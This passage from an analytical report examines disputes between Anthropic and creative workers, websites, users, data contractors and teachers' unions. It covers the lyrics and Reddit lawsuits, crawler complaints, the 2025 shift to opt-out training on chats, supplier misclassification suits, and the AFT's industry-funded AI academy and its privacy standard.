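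In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule for them without a trial. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, outlines their argument. On the first fair use factor, they contend that Anthropic trained Claude partly to answer requests for lyrics, the same purpose the lyrics already serve. On the fourth, they argue that machine-written lyrics flood the streaming services and reduce income from human songs. They also quote Amodei as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content," and say that Anthropic added its guardrails only after they sued.

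The argument about flooding, which lawyers call market dilution, depends on how streaming services pay songwriters. Subscribers' money goes into a limited pool, so money paid out for machine-made songs no longer goes to songwriters. Anthropic mainly disputes that this is legally relevant, arguing that the fourth fair use factor covers copies that replace the original, not ordinary competition from new songs. Judge Alsup would probably accept that reading, though Judge Chhabria probably wouldn't.

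Anthropic could also point to Universal's recent statement to investors that it saw no sign that dilution from AI was a material issue for its revenue. This weakens the publishers' claim that they have already been harmed. It is much weaker evidence about individual songwriters, who may lose work long before a company of Universal's size notices. The fourth fair use factor also covers harm to potential markets, which could grow as AI music improves.

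A later exchange reveals more about the dispute over consent. Anthropic had said it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. The publishers replied that this defeats its fair-use defense, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), presumably because a company has less excuse for copying a work it doesn't need. Anthropic answered in September that it had needed essentially all the text publicly available on the internet. It said lyrics were a byproduct and made up a tiny fraction of hundreds of billions of words, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

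That may turn out to be a good legal defense. It is also a fair statement of what creative workers object to, because a company that needs everything on the public web can't ask each writer first. (Website owners have their own disputes with Anthropic about how it collects that text.)

Lee heard the arguments on October 21, 2026. Matt Oppenheim, for the publishers, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, or about 650 a day. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics showed that demand for the publishers' songs was under threat. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, replied that the publishers had identified no specific harm from Claude or any other language model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* described Lee as open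 to the company's defense.

She sounded less friendly nine days later. In Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. The categories matter because a song that Claude reproduces word for word is much easier to call infringement than a garbled version, and a new song in a familiar style is the hardest to call infringement. As of early December 2026, Lee did not appear to have ruled.

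Even at $150,000 a song, damages for the 499 songs in this case would come to only about $75 million. A ruling that training on lyrics was not fair use would matter far more, because it would encourage similar claims against every lab.

### The second lyrics case

The publishers learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files, to download pirated books. They believed some of those books contained their lyrics and sheet music. They asked to add piracy claims to their first suit, but Lee refused in October 2025, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). They therefore filed a second suit, Concord II, in January 2026, which names Amodei and his co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants alongside the company.

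This case covers 20,517 works, and the publishers want more than $3 billion, roughly the total at the maximum of $150,000 per work. The total would be about $64 million at the rate the authors accepted and about $15 million at the legal minimum. The demand is therefore an opening position and a poor indication of what Anthropic is likely to pay.

In August Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claim about removing copyright notices. It also asked her to dismiss the claim about Claude's outputs, arguing that the complaint contained no example of a copied lyric. Amodei asked her to dismiss the claim that he had personally infringed copyright by torrenting. The publishers replied that a chief executive who directs the copying is directly liable, and alleged that Amodei had directed employees to torrent from LibGen and PiLiMi, as PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers'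 direct torrenting* (2026) reports.

On November 4 Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Neither motion had challenged the claims that Anthropic torrented the books and copied lyrics for training, and Amodei had not challenged a separate claim that he contributed to infringement by others. The accusation most damaging to the company's reputation has therefore probably survived. No later ruling had emerged by early December.

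More suits are pending. BMG sued over 493 compositions in March 2026, and part of that case has a hearing on February 24, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). Sony and Warner followed in late August with a suit over "tens of thousands" of songs. They want up to $150,000 for each song, according to Hong's *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (2026).

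### What authors, musicians and actors ask for

The plaintiffs in the music cases are large companies, whose interests differ from those of songwriters. Writers' and performers' own groups have fairly consistently asked for consent, payment and disclosure.

The Authors Guild, a professional organization for American writers, set out the first two demands in a 2023 open letter that thousands of authors signed. The signers asked AI companies to get permission before using their work, to pay for past and continuing use, and to pay when a model draws on their work in its output, even if current law doesn't treat that output as infringement. They addressed the letter to the heads of six companies, not including Anthropic, so the demands began as a complaint about the industry and were directed at Anthropic only later.

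Musicians worry more about replacement. In April 2024 the Artist Rights Alliance, a musicians' advocacy group, published a letter in which more than 200 artists asked technology companies not to build or use tools that undermine or replace human songwriters and performers, or deny them fair pay. Licensing wouldn't fully meet that demand, because a model trained on licensed music could still replace musicians.

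Copyright does little for actors, because a performer usually doesn't own the film and no one can copyright a face or a voice. SAG-AFTRA has therefore concentrated on control over digital replicas, through contracts and laws separate from copyright. But along with the American Federation of Musicians and thousands of individuals, it also signed an October 2024 statement that called the unlicensed use of creative works for AI training an unjust threat to livelihoods.

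Disclosure makes the other demands enforceable, since writers can't ask for payment if they don't know a company used their books. Bartz and the other plaintiffs learned the scale of Anthropic's library only because they sued. In 2024 the Authors Guild, SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds supported then-Representative Adam Schiff's federal bill, which would have required AI companies to file a list of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model.

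Anthropic could meet some of these demands more easily than others. It has already paid for pirated books, and it could publish a list of its sources without changing how it trains a model. Asking for consent first would be harder, because Anthropic would have to give up much of the text it says it needed and abandon the position its lawyers defend in court.

### Sharing a platform with a defendant

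This conflict gives creative workers' groups a good reason to keep their distance, but public refusals to appear beside Anthropic are hard to find. These groups have publicly voiced criticism and supported the people suing.

According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI and copyright, the Artist Rights Alliance, the Black Music Action Coalition, the Music Artists Coalition, Songwriters of North America and the Authors Guild all backed the publishers in briefs filed in the first lyrics case. Several of them joined briefs with the trade associations of the record labels and publishers, with which artists often quarrel over pay. They evidently considered the dispute with Anthropic important enough to set those quarrels aside.

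One can infer why such a group might turn down a joint event or a friendly press release. Plaintiffs who want the highest damages have to show that Anthropic knowingly broke the law, which would be awkward if their own guild were praising the company as the responsible one. Anthropic's safety reputation also has commercial value, and authors whose books it pirated may resent helping to build it. The plaintiffs come close to saying so in the "mockery" line of the Bartz complaint. But these are only possible reasons, and they don't show that any group has made such a decision.

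Copyright lawsuits don't always stop creative groups and record companies from settling or cooperating with AI companies, however. The Authors Guild welcomed the Bartz settlement, and its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, called it an excellent result. Record companies have gone further, since lawsuits in the music business are often a way to bargain over licenses. Universal and Warner sued the AI music company Udio, then settled and signed licensing deals with it, while Sony continued its suit. SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI both endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas, while the Authors Guild was suing OpenAI.

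### Anthropic paid, and its rivals copied too

The simplest defense of Anthropic is that it was the first AI company to settle a major US copyright case, and that the settlement pays for hundreds of thousands of books. It could instead have tried to exhaust the authors by going to trial and then appealing.

Anthropic settled only after a judge had ruled against it on piracy and allowed the authors to sue as a group. Most of the credit for the payment belongs to the authors, their lawyers and the court. The settlement is good evidence that Anthropic responds to legal pressure, but it gives little reason to think the company would treat authors well without it.

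A second defense of Anthropic is that its rivals do the same, which is largely true. OpenAI and Meta also argue that they may train on copyrighted work without permission, and Meta used shadow libraries and won its case. An author who boycotts Claude on these grounds and switches to Meta's Muse has gained nothing. Anthropic's record is arguably better, since it later bought and scanned books lawfully and has paid more than anyone else.

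This defense is awkward for campaigns that want to exempt Anthropic from criticism. If every frontier lab makes the same claim about other people's work, the claim is no reason to single out Anthropic or to spare it. A creative workers' group that wants a rule on consent needs that rule to bind every lab, including Anthropic, which has been fighting the point in several courts at once.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief for Anthropic

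The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that has fought surveillance and corporate control of technology for over 30 years, supports Anthropic in the first lyrics case. Its lawyers state in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that no party wrote or paid for the brief.

EFF compares Claude to the videotape recorder, which film studios predicted would ruin them. The Supreme Court refused in 1984 to extend copyright law to stop it, and Hollywood survived as a market in video rental followed. EFF sees Claude, too, as a general-purpose tool, which people use for countless things besides lyrics. It also objects to the publishers' portrayal of songs appearing at the push of a button. People choose the prompts, reject results and try again, and some of them are serious artists. One of EFF's examples is Nettrice Gaskins, who used AI to make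 a portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler that has hung in San Francisco's airport.

The videotape comparison is weak because a video recorder could only copy films, while songwriters object that Claude can write songs. EFF's argument about licensing is stronger. If companies must license everything they train on, only the richest can afford to build models, and the few large copyright owners can veto the rest. Anthropic can survive a $1.5 billion bill that would ruin a university laboratory. People who worry about concentrated power should take this argument seriously, even if they dislike the company it benefits here.

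EFF concedes that AI may harm some people and argues that copyright is the wrong way to help them. Unions can bargain for screenwriters and actors, but most novelists and songwriters have no employer to bargain with, so copyright is nearly their only protection. They would find EFF's argument more persuasive if EFF proposed another way to protect them.

Its allies in the case are mostly industry groups, including NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, although a group of copyright professors also filed for Anthropic. Copyright therefore divides groups that a progressive campaign might hope to unite. The Authors Guild and EFF could both support a law that requires labs to report accidents, but they could not both support one that makes labs license their training data, so a coalition that includes both would have to leave that demand out. EFF is defending a legal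 rule that would help any developer, which does not make it Anthropic's partner or prevent it from criticizing the company on other issues.

### SB 1047

Creative workers have already backed an AI safety bill, California's SB 1047 in 2024, without first settling their copyright disputes with AI companies. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and protect employees who reported dangers. It covered catastrophes such as attacks on power grids and contained nothing about consent or payment for training data.

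SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and more than 100 actors, directors and writers, including Mark Ruffalo and Shonda Rhimes, signed an open letter asking Governor Newsom to make it law. This put them on the same side as AI safety campaigners and fairly close to Anthropic. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, obtained some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, while OpenAI opposed the bill.

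SAG-AFTRA didn't have to trade anything to support the safety bill, SB 1047. Its members got protection for their own work from two separate bills the union wanted, on digital replicas of living and dead performers, which Newsom signed at the union's headquarters twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047. The union didn't have to praise Anthropic either. Weeks after the veto, it signed the statement condemning unlicensed training, a practice Anthropic was already defending in court.

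## Scraped websites, users' conversations and data workers

Books and lyrics are only a small part of Claude's training data, which also includes web pages, users' conversations, and material that contract workers write or rate. These practices affect far more people than the copyright cases do, and most of those people have no guild or publisher to bargain for them.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Labs collect web pages with crawlers, programs that automatically visit sites and copy their contents. The discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on June 4, 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had copied comments from millions of users to train Claude, although Reddit had asked the company not to, and that Anthropic had never asked the users for consent (Fortune, 2025). Reddit counted more than 100,000 visits by the bots after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

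Reddit also attacked Anthropic's reputation, writing in its complaint that the company "bills itself as the white knight of the AI industry" and that its emphasis on trust and honesty amounts to "empty marketing gimmicks" (Claims Journal, 2025). To show that Anthropic knew the posts were valuable, Reddit cited a 2021 paper that Dario Amodei co-wrote. The paper listed Reddit's forums on gardening, history and personal advice as useful for teaching a model how people communicate (Business Standard, 2025).

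Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of its user agreement, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers and with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It made no copyright claim. Reddit's users generally own the copyright in their posts, and copyright claims are also harder to prove, Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Anthropic denied Reddit's claims and had the case moved to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. Treating it as a copyright case would have helped the company, because fair use is a defense to copyright claims but not to claims about a broken contract.

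The argument depended on preemption, the rule that a federal law can override state laws on the same matter. The Copyright Act overrides a state claim if copyright covers the kind of work involved and the claim protects the same rights as copyright. Judge Trina Thompson accepted that Reddit's content probably met the first condition. But she found that every claim involved something more than copying, such as limits on how visitors may use the site, the burden on its servers, or promises to users about their privacy. In March 2026 she sent the case back to state court.

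Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, pointed out that the court's order is easy to misread. The judge wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, which sounds like a verdict, but she was deciding only which court should hear the case, and she relied on Reddit's own allegations. As of late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer those allegations on the merits. At the hearing, its lawyer agreed that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but forbids scraping, though he didn't concede that Anthropic had accepted the agreement.

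If Reddit wins, site owners could forbid AI training in their terms of use even where copyright law would allow it. That would give them a good deal of power over every lab, but it would do less for the people who write the posts. Reddit licenses users' comments to Google and OpenAI and doesn't share the money with the users, so its complaint about "commercial exploitation" is partly about not being paid. Its privacy complaint is stronger, because a user who deletes a post can expect Reddit to remove it but has no way to remove it from a copy that Anthropic made.

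Besides Anthropic, Reddit has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and the data scraper SerpApi, alleging in October 2025 that they took Reddit posts from Google's search results. A federal judge in Manhattan let most of that case go ahead, Law360 reported in *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Mike Masnick had objected in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that companies are closing off the open web and charging for access. His worry resembles the Electronic Frontier Foundation's about licensing. It also applies to the Anthropic case, but less strongly, because Reddit accuses Anthropic of taking posts from Reddit's own site.

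Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for a license, so Anthropic compares badly with its two main rivals on this one site. But a license with one large site is weak evidence of how a lab treats the millions of sites too small to negotiate one.

### Complaints about Anthropic's crawler

Smaller sites have complained mostly about traffic. In July 2024 Kyle Wiens, chief executive of the repair-guide site iFixit, said that Anthropic's crawler had hit its servers a million times in a day, although iFixit's terms prohibited using its content for training. Matt Barrie, chief executive of the job marketplace Freelancer.com, reported 3.5 million visits from the crawler in four hours. That much traffic can slow a site down, and the owner pays for the bandwidth.

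Anthropic answered that its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the bots it wants to keep out. This seems to have been true for iFixit, where the visits stopped once Wiens added the crawler to the file. But this leaves it to site owners to learn the crawler's name and block it before it arrives. Changing the file afterwards doesn't remove anything from a model already trained on the site's pages.

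Other labs run crawlers under the same arrangement, but Anthropic may have sent websites fewer visitors in return. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for a large share of the web, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic fetched tens of thousands of pages for each visitor it sent to a website, compared with roughly a thousand for OpenAI. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it has an interest in such figures. Claude also had far fewer users than ChatGPT and initially lacked web search, which explains some of the gap.

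AI ethics critics object to scraping on privacy grounds as well as over server costs. Mehtab Khan and DAIR's Alex Hanna argue that scraping takes personal information out of the setting where people shared it and gives them no practical way to opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) draws on that argument and adds that scraped data can include details that search engines had buried or that someone published after a data breach. People can't use a robots.txt file to protect details that appear on somebody else's website.

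### The 2025 change to consumer terms

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed, and it normally kept chats for 30 days. On August 28, it announced new terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic now keeps new or resumed chats for five years if the user allows training, and the 30-day limit still applies if the user refuses. Existing users had until October 8 to accept the terms, and after that date they had to choose whether to allow training before they could continue using Claude.

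Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. That is more accurate because the pop-up showed existing users a large "Accept" button and a much smaller switch already set to allow training. Some people will have agreed without noticing the switch. Anthropic did send an email and show every user a notice, so Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) was unfair to call it a "quiet change," and the default setting is a better target for criticism.

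Part of the change favored users. The new terms let Anthropic keep submitted feedback for five years, down from ten under its 2024 terms. Anthropic doesn't use deleted chats in later training. It also says it filters or obscures sensitive data and doesn't sell users' data to third parties.

Anthropic said it wanted the chats mainly to improve its systems for detecting scams and abuse and to make later models better at skills such as coding. Wheeler noticed that the policy also cites a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI has a positive impact on society. To a skeptic this looks like safety language attached to a commercial decision, and that view has some merit. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may train its safety systems on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has refused training. So the new permission mostly adds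 ordinary, unflagged conversations. These can help train a filter not to flag harmless messages, as Anthropic says, but they are also what a company needs to improve its product.

The change brought Anthropic into line with its competitors. King and colleagues compared the privacy policies of six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and found that all six now train on consumers' chats by default.

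| Company | Clear way to opt out of training | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days if the user refuses training |
| Google | Partly | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Microsoft | Yes | A limited period |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely |
| Meta | None specified | Indefinitely |
| Amazon | None specified | Indefinitely |

These are the normal rules, but every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Anthropic is in the middle, offering a clearer way to opt out than Meta does but keeping chats for much longer than Google's usual period. It was also stricter than most about children, accepting no users under 18, although it didn't verify users' ages.

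Business customers get better terms than consumers. The 2025 change excluded companies, governments and educational institutions that buy Claude under commercial terms. A university that pays for Claude for Education is excluded automatically, while a student on the free plan has to opt out. King and colleagues found this two-tier system across the industry. In November 2026 Anthropic also let enterprise customers who use its Mythos and Fable models keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). A consumer policy that took effect in July 2026 said for the first time that Anthropic might collect biometric data, though only with consent, according to Clubic's *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude* (2026).

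Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, wants a federal privacy law and a rule that companies may train on chats only if users opt in. Anthropic voluntarily followed the opt-in rule until September 2025. Its reversal is good evidence for the argument that a lab's voluntary standards last only until they conflict with its commercial interests.

### The people who rate and write training data

Once a model has learned from text, people rate its answers, write better ones and try to provoke harmful ones, and the lab trains the model on the results. Labs usually hire these people through suppliers. Much of what the public knows about this work concerns companies other than Anthropic. The best-known case, in which Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labeling violent and sexual text, involved OpenAI and its contractor Sama, so it isn't evidence about Anthropic.

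Two current suppliers, Mercor and Surge AI, have reported connections with Anthropic. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, hires contractors to give feedback on models. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that its clients have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The investment research firm Sacra names Anthropic among about a dozen labs behind Surge's growth, and estimates that Surge manages around 50,000 contractors with 130 full-time employees, or nearly 400 contractors per employee. Surge's connection with Anthropic is less certain than Mercor's because Sacra produces estimates for investors.

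The best evidence on pay comes from an older project that used other suppliers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes recruiting 324 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance platform Upwork to provoke a model into harmful answers. By Anthropic's account, the workers earned at least California's minimum wage, far more than the Kenyan workers got. But this was only one project, and Anthropic has published little about what people earn for training recent versions of Claude.

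Workers have gone to court over their treatment. By April 2026 Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions after a data breach. In May a lawsuit accused a hiring startup that supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of treating more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Law360's description of the startup would fit Mercor. In June a startup with the same three clients asked a federal judge in Texas to send a misclassification case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private, and workers usually have to bring their cases individually, so small claims are hardly worth pursuing.

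Surge faces a similar suit, filed in California in May 2025. California entitles employees, but not contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay, and meal and rest breaks. The workers allege that Surge deliberately misclassified them as contractors and gained a "major windfall in labor costs," as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The clients named in that report were Meta and OpenAI, so the suit doesn't show that anyone working on Claude was underpaid. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the Surge workers, has also sued Scale AI, but its account of that case doesn't connect Scale with Anthropic.

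Critics infer that labs use suppliers to get cheap, flexible labor while the suppliers bear the legal risk. The workers have sued the suppliers, but no court has decided whether the workers were employees. Still, Anthropic is a large enough customer to insist on minimum pay or employee status in its contracts, and it has published nothing to indicate that it does.

Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method partly answers the older complaint about disturbing material. It uses a model to rate answers against written principles, which replaces some human ratings and spares people from reading the worst text. It doesn't help with wages or job security, and someone who loses rating work to a model may not see it as an improvement.

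Data workers have begun to organize. Kenyan workers have formed a Data Labelers Association, and contractors who rate Google's AI have organized with the Alphabet Workers Union. DAIR supports the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers investigate and describe their own workplaces. No comparable group appears to have formed among data workers on Claude.

### Why resembling its rivals is enough

Anthropic is worse than some rivals in its use of Reddit data, better than Meta on letting people opt out, and apparently shares suppliers with both Meta and OpenAI. None of this makes it the worst of the labs. Its old rule on users' chats, which it has since dropped, was the clearest difference between its treatment of people's data and that of other labs.

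For the objectors, it is enough that Anthropic shares these practices with other labs, because they aren't the ones asking for special treatment. A campaign that exempts Anthropic from its criticism has to explain what the company does differently, and arguments about catastrophic risk don't address a contractor's demand for overtime pay. A group that criticizes Meta and OpenAI for relying on misclassified workers can't sensibly spare Anthropic, which uses the same supplier. As with copyright, though, practices that the labs share are a poor reason to boycott Anthropic alone.

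## Unions and money from AI labs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned in an interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Anthropic sells Claude to the employers who would cut those jobs, so it would earn money from sales that contribute to the losses.

Amodei deserves some credit for the warning, since he could have promised that new jobs would replace the old ones. He also suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, which would have cost Anthropic money. But a warning doesn't give workers a say in how their employer uses the technology or a share of what it saves, which are what they want from a union.

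Union leaders tend to direct this complaint at the whole industry. In April 2026, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, the heads of several large unions joined Senator Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs." Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous." Sanders said that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison "and others" wanted to replace human workers. He didn't name Amodei, who had predicted that AI would replace workers. Sanders was talking about the richest people on Earth and probably picked the most famous ones, though the omission could be a small case of exempting a lab.

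Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), spoke at the same event. She was in a more awkward position than the others because three AI companies were paying for her union's AI training.

### The American Federation of Teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) represents about 1.8 million teachers, school staff, college faculty, public employees and nurses. On July 8, 2025, it launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT). Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million over five years. The training is free for all AFT members, according to Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). CBS News reported that courses would start at the UFT's building in Manhattan, with centers elsewhere in the country to follow in 2030.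 The academy aims to reach 400,000 educators, about a tenth of the country's teachers.

*American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a critical history written for the union's members, reports that Microsoft gave $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. Anthropic's contribution, which was for 2025, was about 2% of the total. If the academy meets its target, the companies will have spent $57.50 per teacher, including $1.25 from Anthropic. The AFT still calls Anthropic a founding partner alongside the other two.

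The same history traces the idea to the head of Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund, who also teaches at Berkeley and pays dues to an AFT local. He pitched it to Weingarten in January 2025. "We went to them, they didn't come to us," she said of the companies. So the labs probably didn't set out to capture the union, but they had commercial reasons to agree, because teachers who learn on Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude may ask their districts to buy it.

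The union formally controls the curriculum. According to the website of the National Academy for AI Instruction, the AFT "retains full control over content and messaging." The Independent reported that educators design and lead the courses using tools from several companies, and that the union owns the resulting intellectual property. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, accepted a $325,000 grant from Microsoft for its own AI training and set similar terms.

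But as of August 2025 the AFT had not published its contracts with the companies or a full account of the money, so members could not check the terms for themselves. Control over the curriculum also does less to limit the companies' influence than it may seem, because even a course that is rigorous about privacy and bias can make thousands of teachers more comfortable with the funders' products.

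The academy says on its website that the union acted out of "strategic necessity" rather than blind trust, and repeats the saying that "you're either at the table or on the menu." At a labor conference in January 2024, Weingarten said that technology companies had tried to replace teachers about 20 years earlier and had failed. The companies then realized that they needed educators to make money, she said, and the union saw that it could work with them on that basis. On the day of the launch, the AFT sent supporters an email under her name that gave the Trump administration's hostility to public education as another reason.

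The AFT could have paid for the academy itself. It collected $220 million in dues in the year to July 2024 and held $60 million in investments. The companies' money comes to $4.6 million a year, or about 2% of those dues. This makes the union's decision to accept the money harder to defend, but it also makes the union less likely to change its policies to keep the funding.

### The California resolutions

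Several of the union's affiliates objected. On September 17, 2025, the governing bodies of United Teachers Los Angeles and United Educators of San Francisco each approved a resolution opposing the AFT's acceptance of the $23 million. The union's California federation went further on October 4, when its State Council passed a resolution opposing the AFT leaders' decision to take money from education technology companies and asking for full disclosure of the union's legal and financial ties to them (CFT, 2025).

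CFT also barred its staff and elected officers from accepting pay from education technology companies or taking part in events those companies sponsor. They also may not help with any AFT initiative that such a company subsidizes, unless the federation's executive council approves.

Unlike most objections from AI ethics researchers and creative workers, the CFT's is a documented refusal to cooperate. It explicitly covers funding from, and joint programs with, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not cover legislation, so a CFT officer could still testify for a bill that Anthropic had endorsed.

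The federation argued that the money created a "massive conflict of interest" because members were trying to keep untested AI tools out of their workplaces and stop managers from using them to supervise or replace staff. Its best example involved a different organization, Khan Academy, which makes an "AI-powered teaching assistant" called Khanmigo. The AFT lets Khan Academy post directly on its lesson-sharing website, but it also represents human teaching assistants, who could reasonably ask why their union was giving a competitor free advertising.

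Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, two critics of classroom technology, urged teachers to force the AFT to break with the AI companies, as it had with the Gates Foundation. The union took $7 million to $11 million from the foundation from 2009 to 2014, depending on the estimate, and Weingarten ended the arrangement after members objected to the foundation's influence on education. In *An Uncomfortable Union* (2026), Cherkin and Champney called the AI partnerships a "strategic error" because they believe the companies want to replace the union's members.

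### Weingarten's account and the 2026 convention

In May 2026, ten months after the launch, Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the academy's curriculum. But she said they had been slower to accept its standards for safety, privacy and data security, because they would have to change their products (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Weingarten negotiated the partnership and had good reason to describe it as a success, so her complaint is more persuasive than her praise.

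She was announcing a plan that the companies can't have enjoyed. It called for schools to:

- ban screens before third grade, with exceptions such as support for disabled students;
- keep AI tools that children use directly out of elementary schools;
- ban chatbots that simulate human relationships for students under 16.

Weingarten also wanted a tax on large technology companies to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. She asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, although her union had just built an academy with money from those developers.

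In July more than 3,000 delegates to the union's convention in Washington made most of this plan union policy. In AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on July 18, they also demanded binding limits on data centers' emissions and water use, and a research consortium free of industry funding. They said that AI companies often use the work of educators, writers and artists without consent or payment. But they also committed the union to promoting the academy as "a trusted, educator-led initiative."

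The Washington Teachers' Union had proposed a much more critical resolution. In its draft, printed in the book of proposed resolutions that the AFT (2026) sent to delegates, it accused the national union of getting too close to companies that push AI into classrooms, "making it harder to demand strict regulations." The resolution would have required the AFT to campaign to block the use of AI until strict rules were in place. The AFT's (2026) report on the day's votes mentions a resolution on AI serving the common good but not this one.

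The leadership's critics won a clause in the final policy that was missing from the executive council's draft. It commits the union to fighting for workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested AI systems adopted without consultation, and to defending them from retaliation. Its wording closely follows a proposal from the Illinois Federation of Teachers. But delegates also re-elected Weingarten to a tenth term, according to Sparks (2026), in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*. They did not make her return the companies' money.

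### The privacy agreements

The companies began signing the academy's standards that autumn, starting with Microsoft on September 9. The AFT and UFT announced an agreement with Anthropic on November 10. Weingarten had said in September that talks with OpenAI were continuing.

The agreement is a contract between the company and the academy. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars a company from training any AI model on student or educator data, even if names are removed, with one narrow exception for safety and security. The company may still use anonymous technical data to fix and improve its products. This is a weakness because, as Sparks (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, AI models can often identify people from supposedly anonymous records.

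Anthropic's terms apply automatically to school districts that already have agreements for Claude for Teachers, a free version for educators that the company launched in July, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) reported that schools decide how long the company keeps data and when it deletes it. Under Microsoft's version, however, districts have to add the protections to their own agreements, according to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*.

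This is a real gain for the union because Anthropic can't drop a contract as easily as it dropped its voluntary rule on consumers' chats. Weingarten called anything less than legally enforceable provisions "simply a wish list."

The harshest criticism of the standard came from the far left. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that Microsoft had signed with an academy it funds and that no teachers had voted on the deal. The site opposes union leaders on principle, but its reading of the contract was careful. The standard lasts only two years unless both sides renew it. It also excludes general-purpose products, even when schools use them, so it probably wouldn't protect a teacher who plans lessons on an ordinary Claude account.

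The academy's funding matters most for enforcement. If a company breaks the rules and fails to fix the problem, the academy may expel it from the standard, which would mean expelling one of its own funders. Districts offer some protection because, according to UFT president Michael Mulgrew, they can end their agreements with Microsoft and seek damages.

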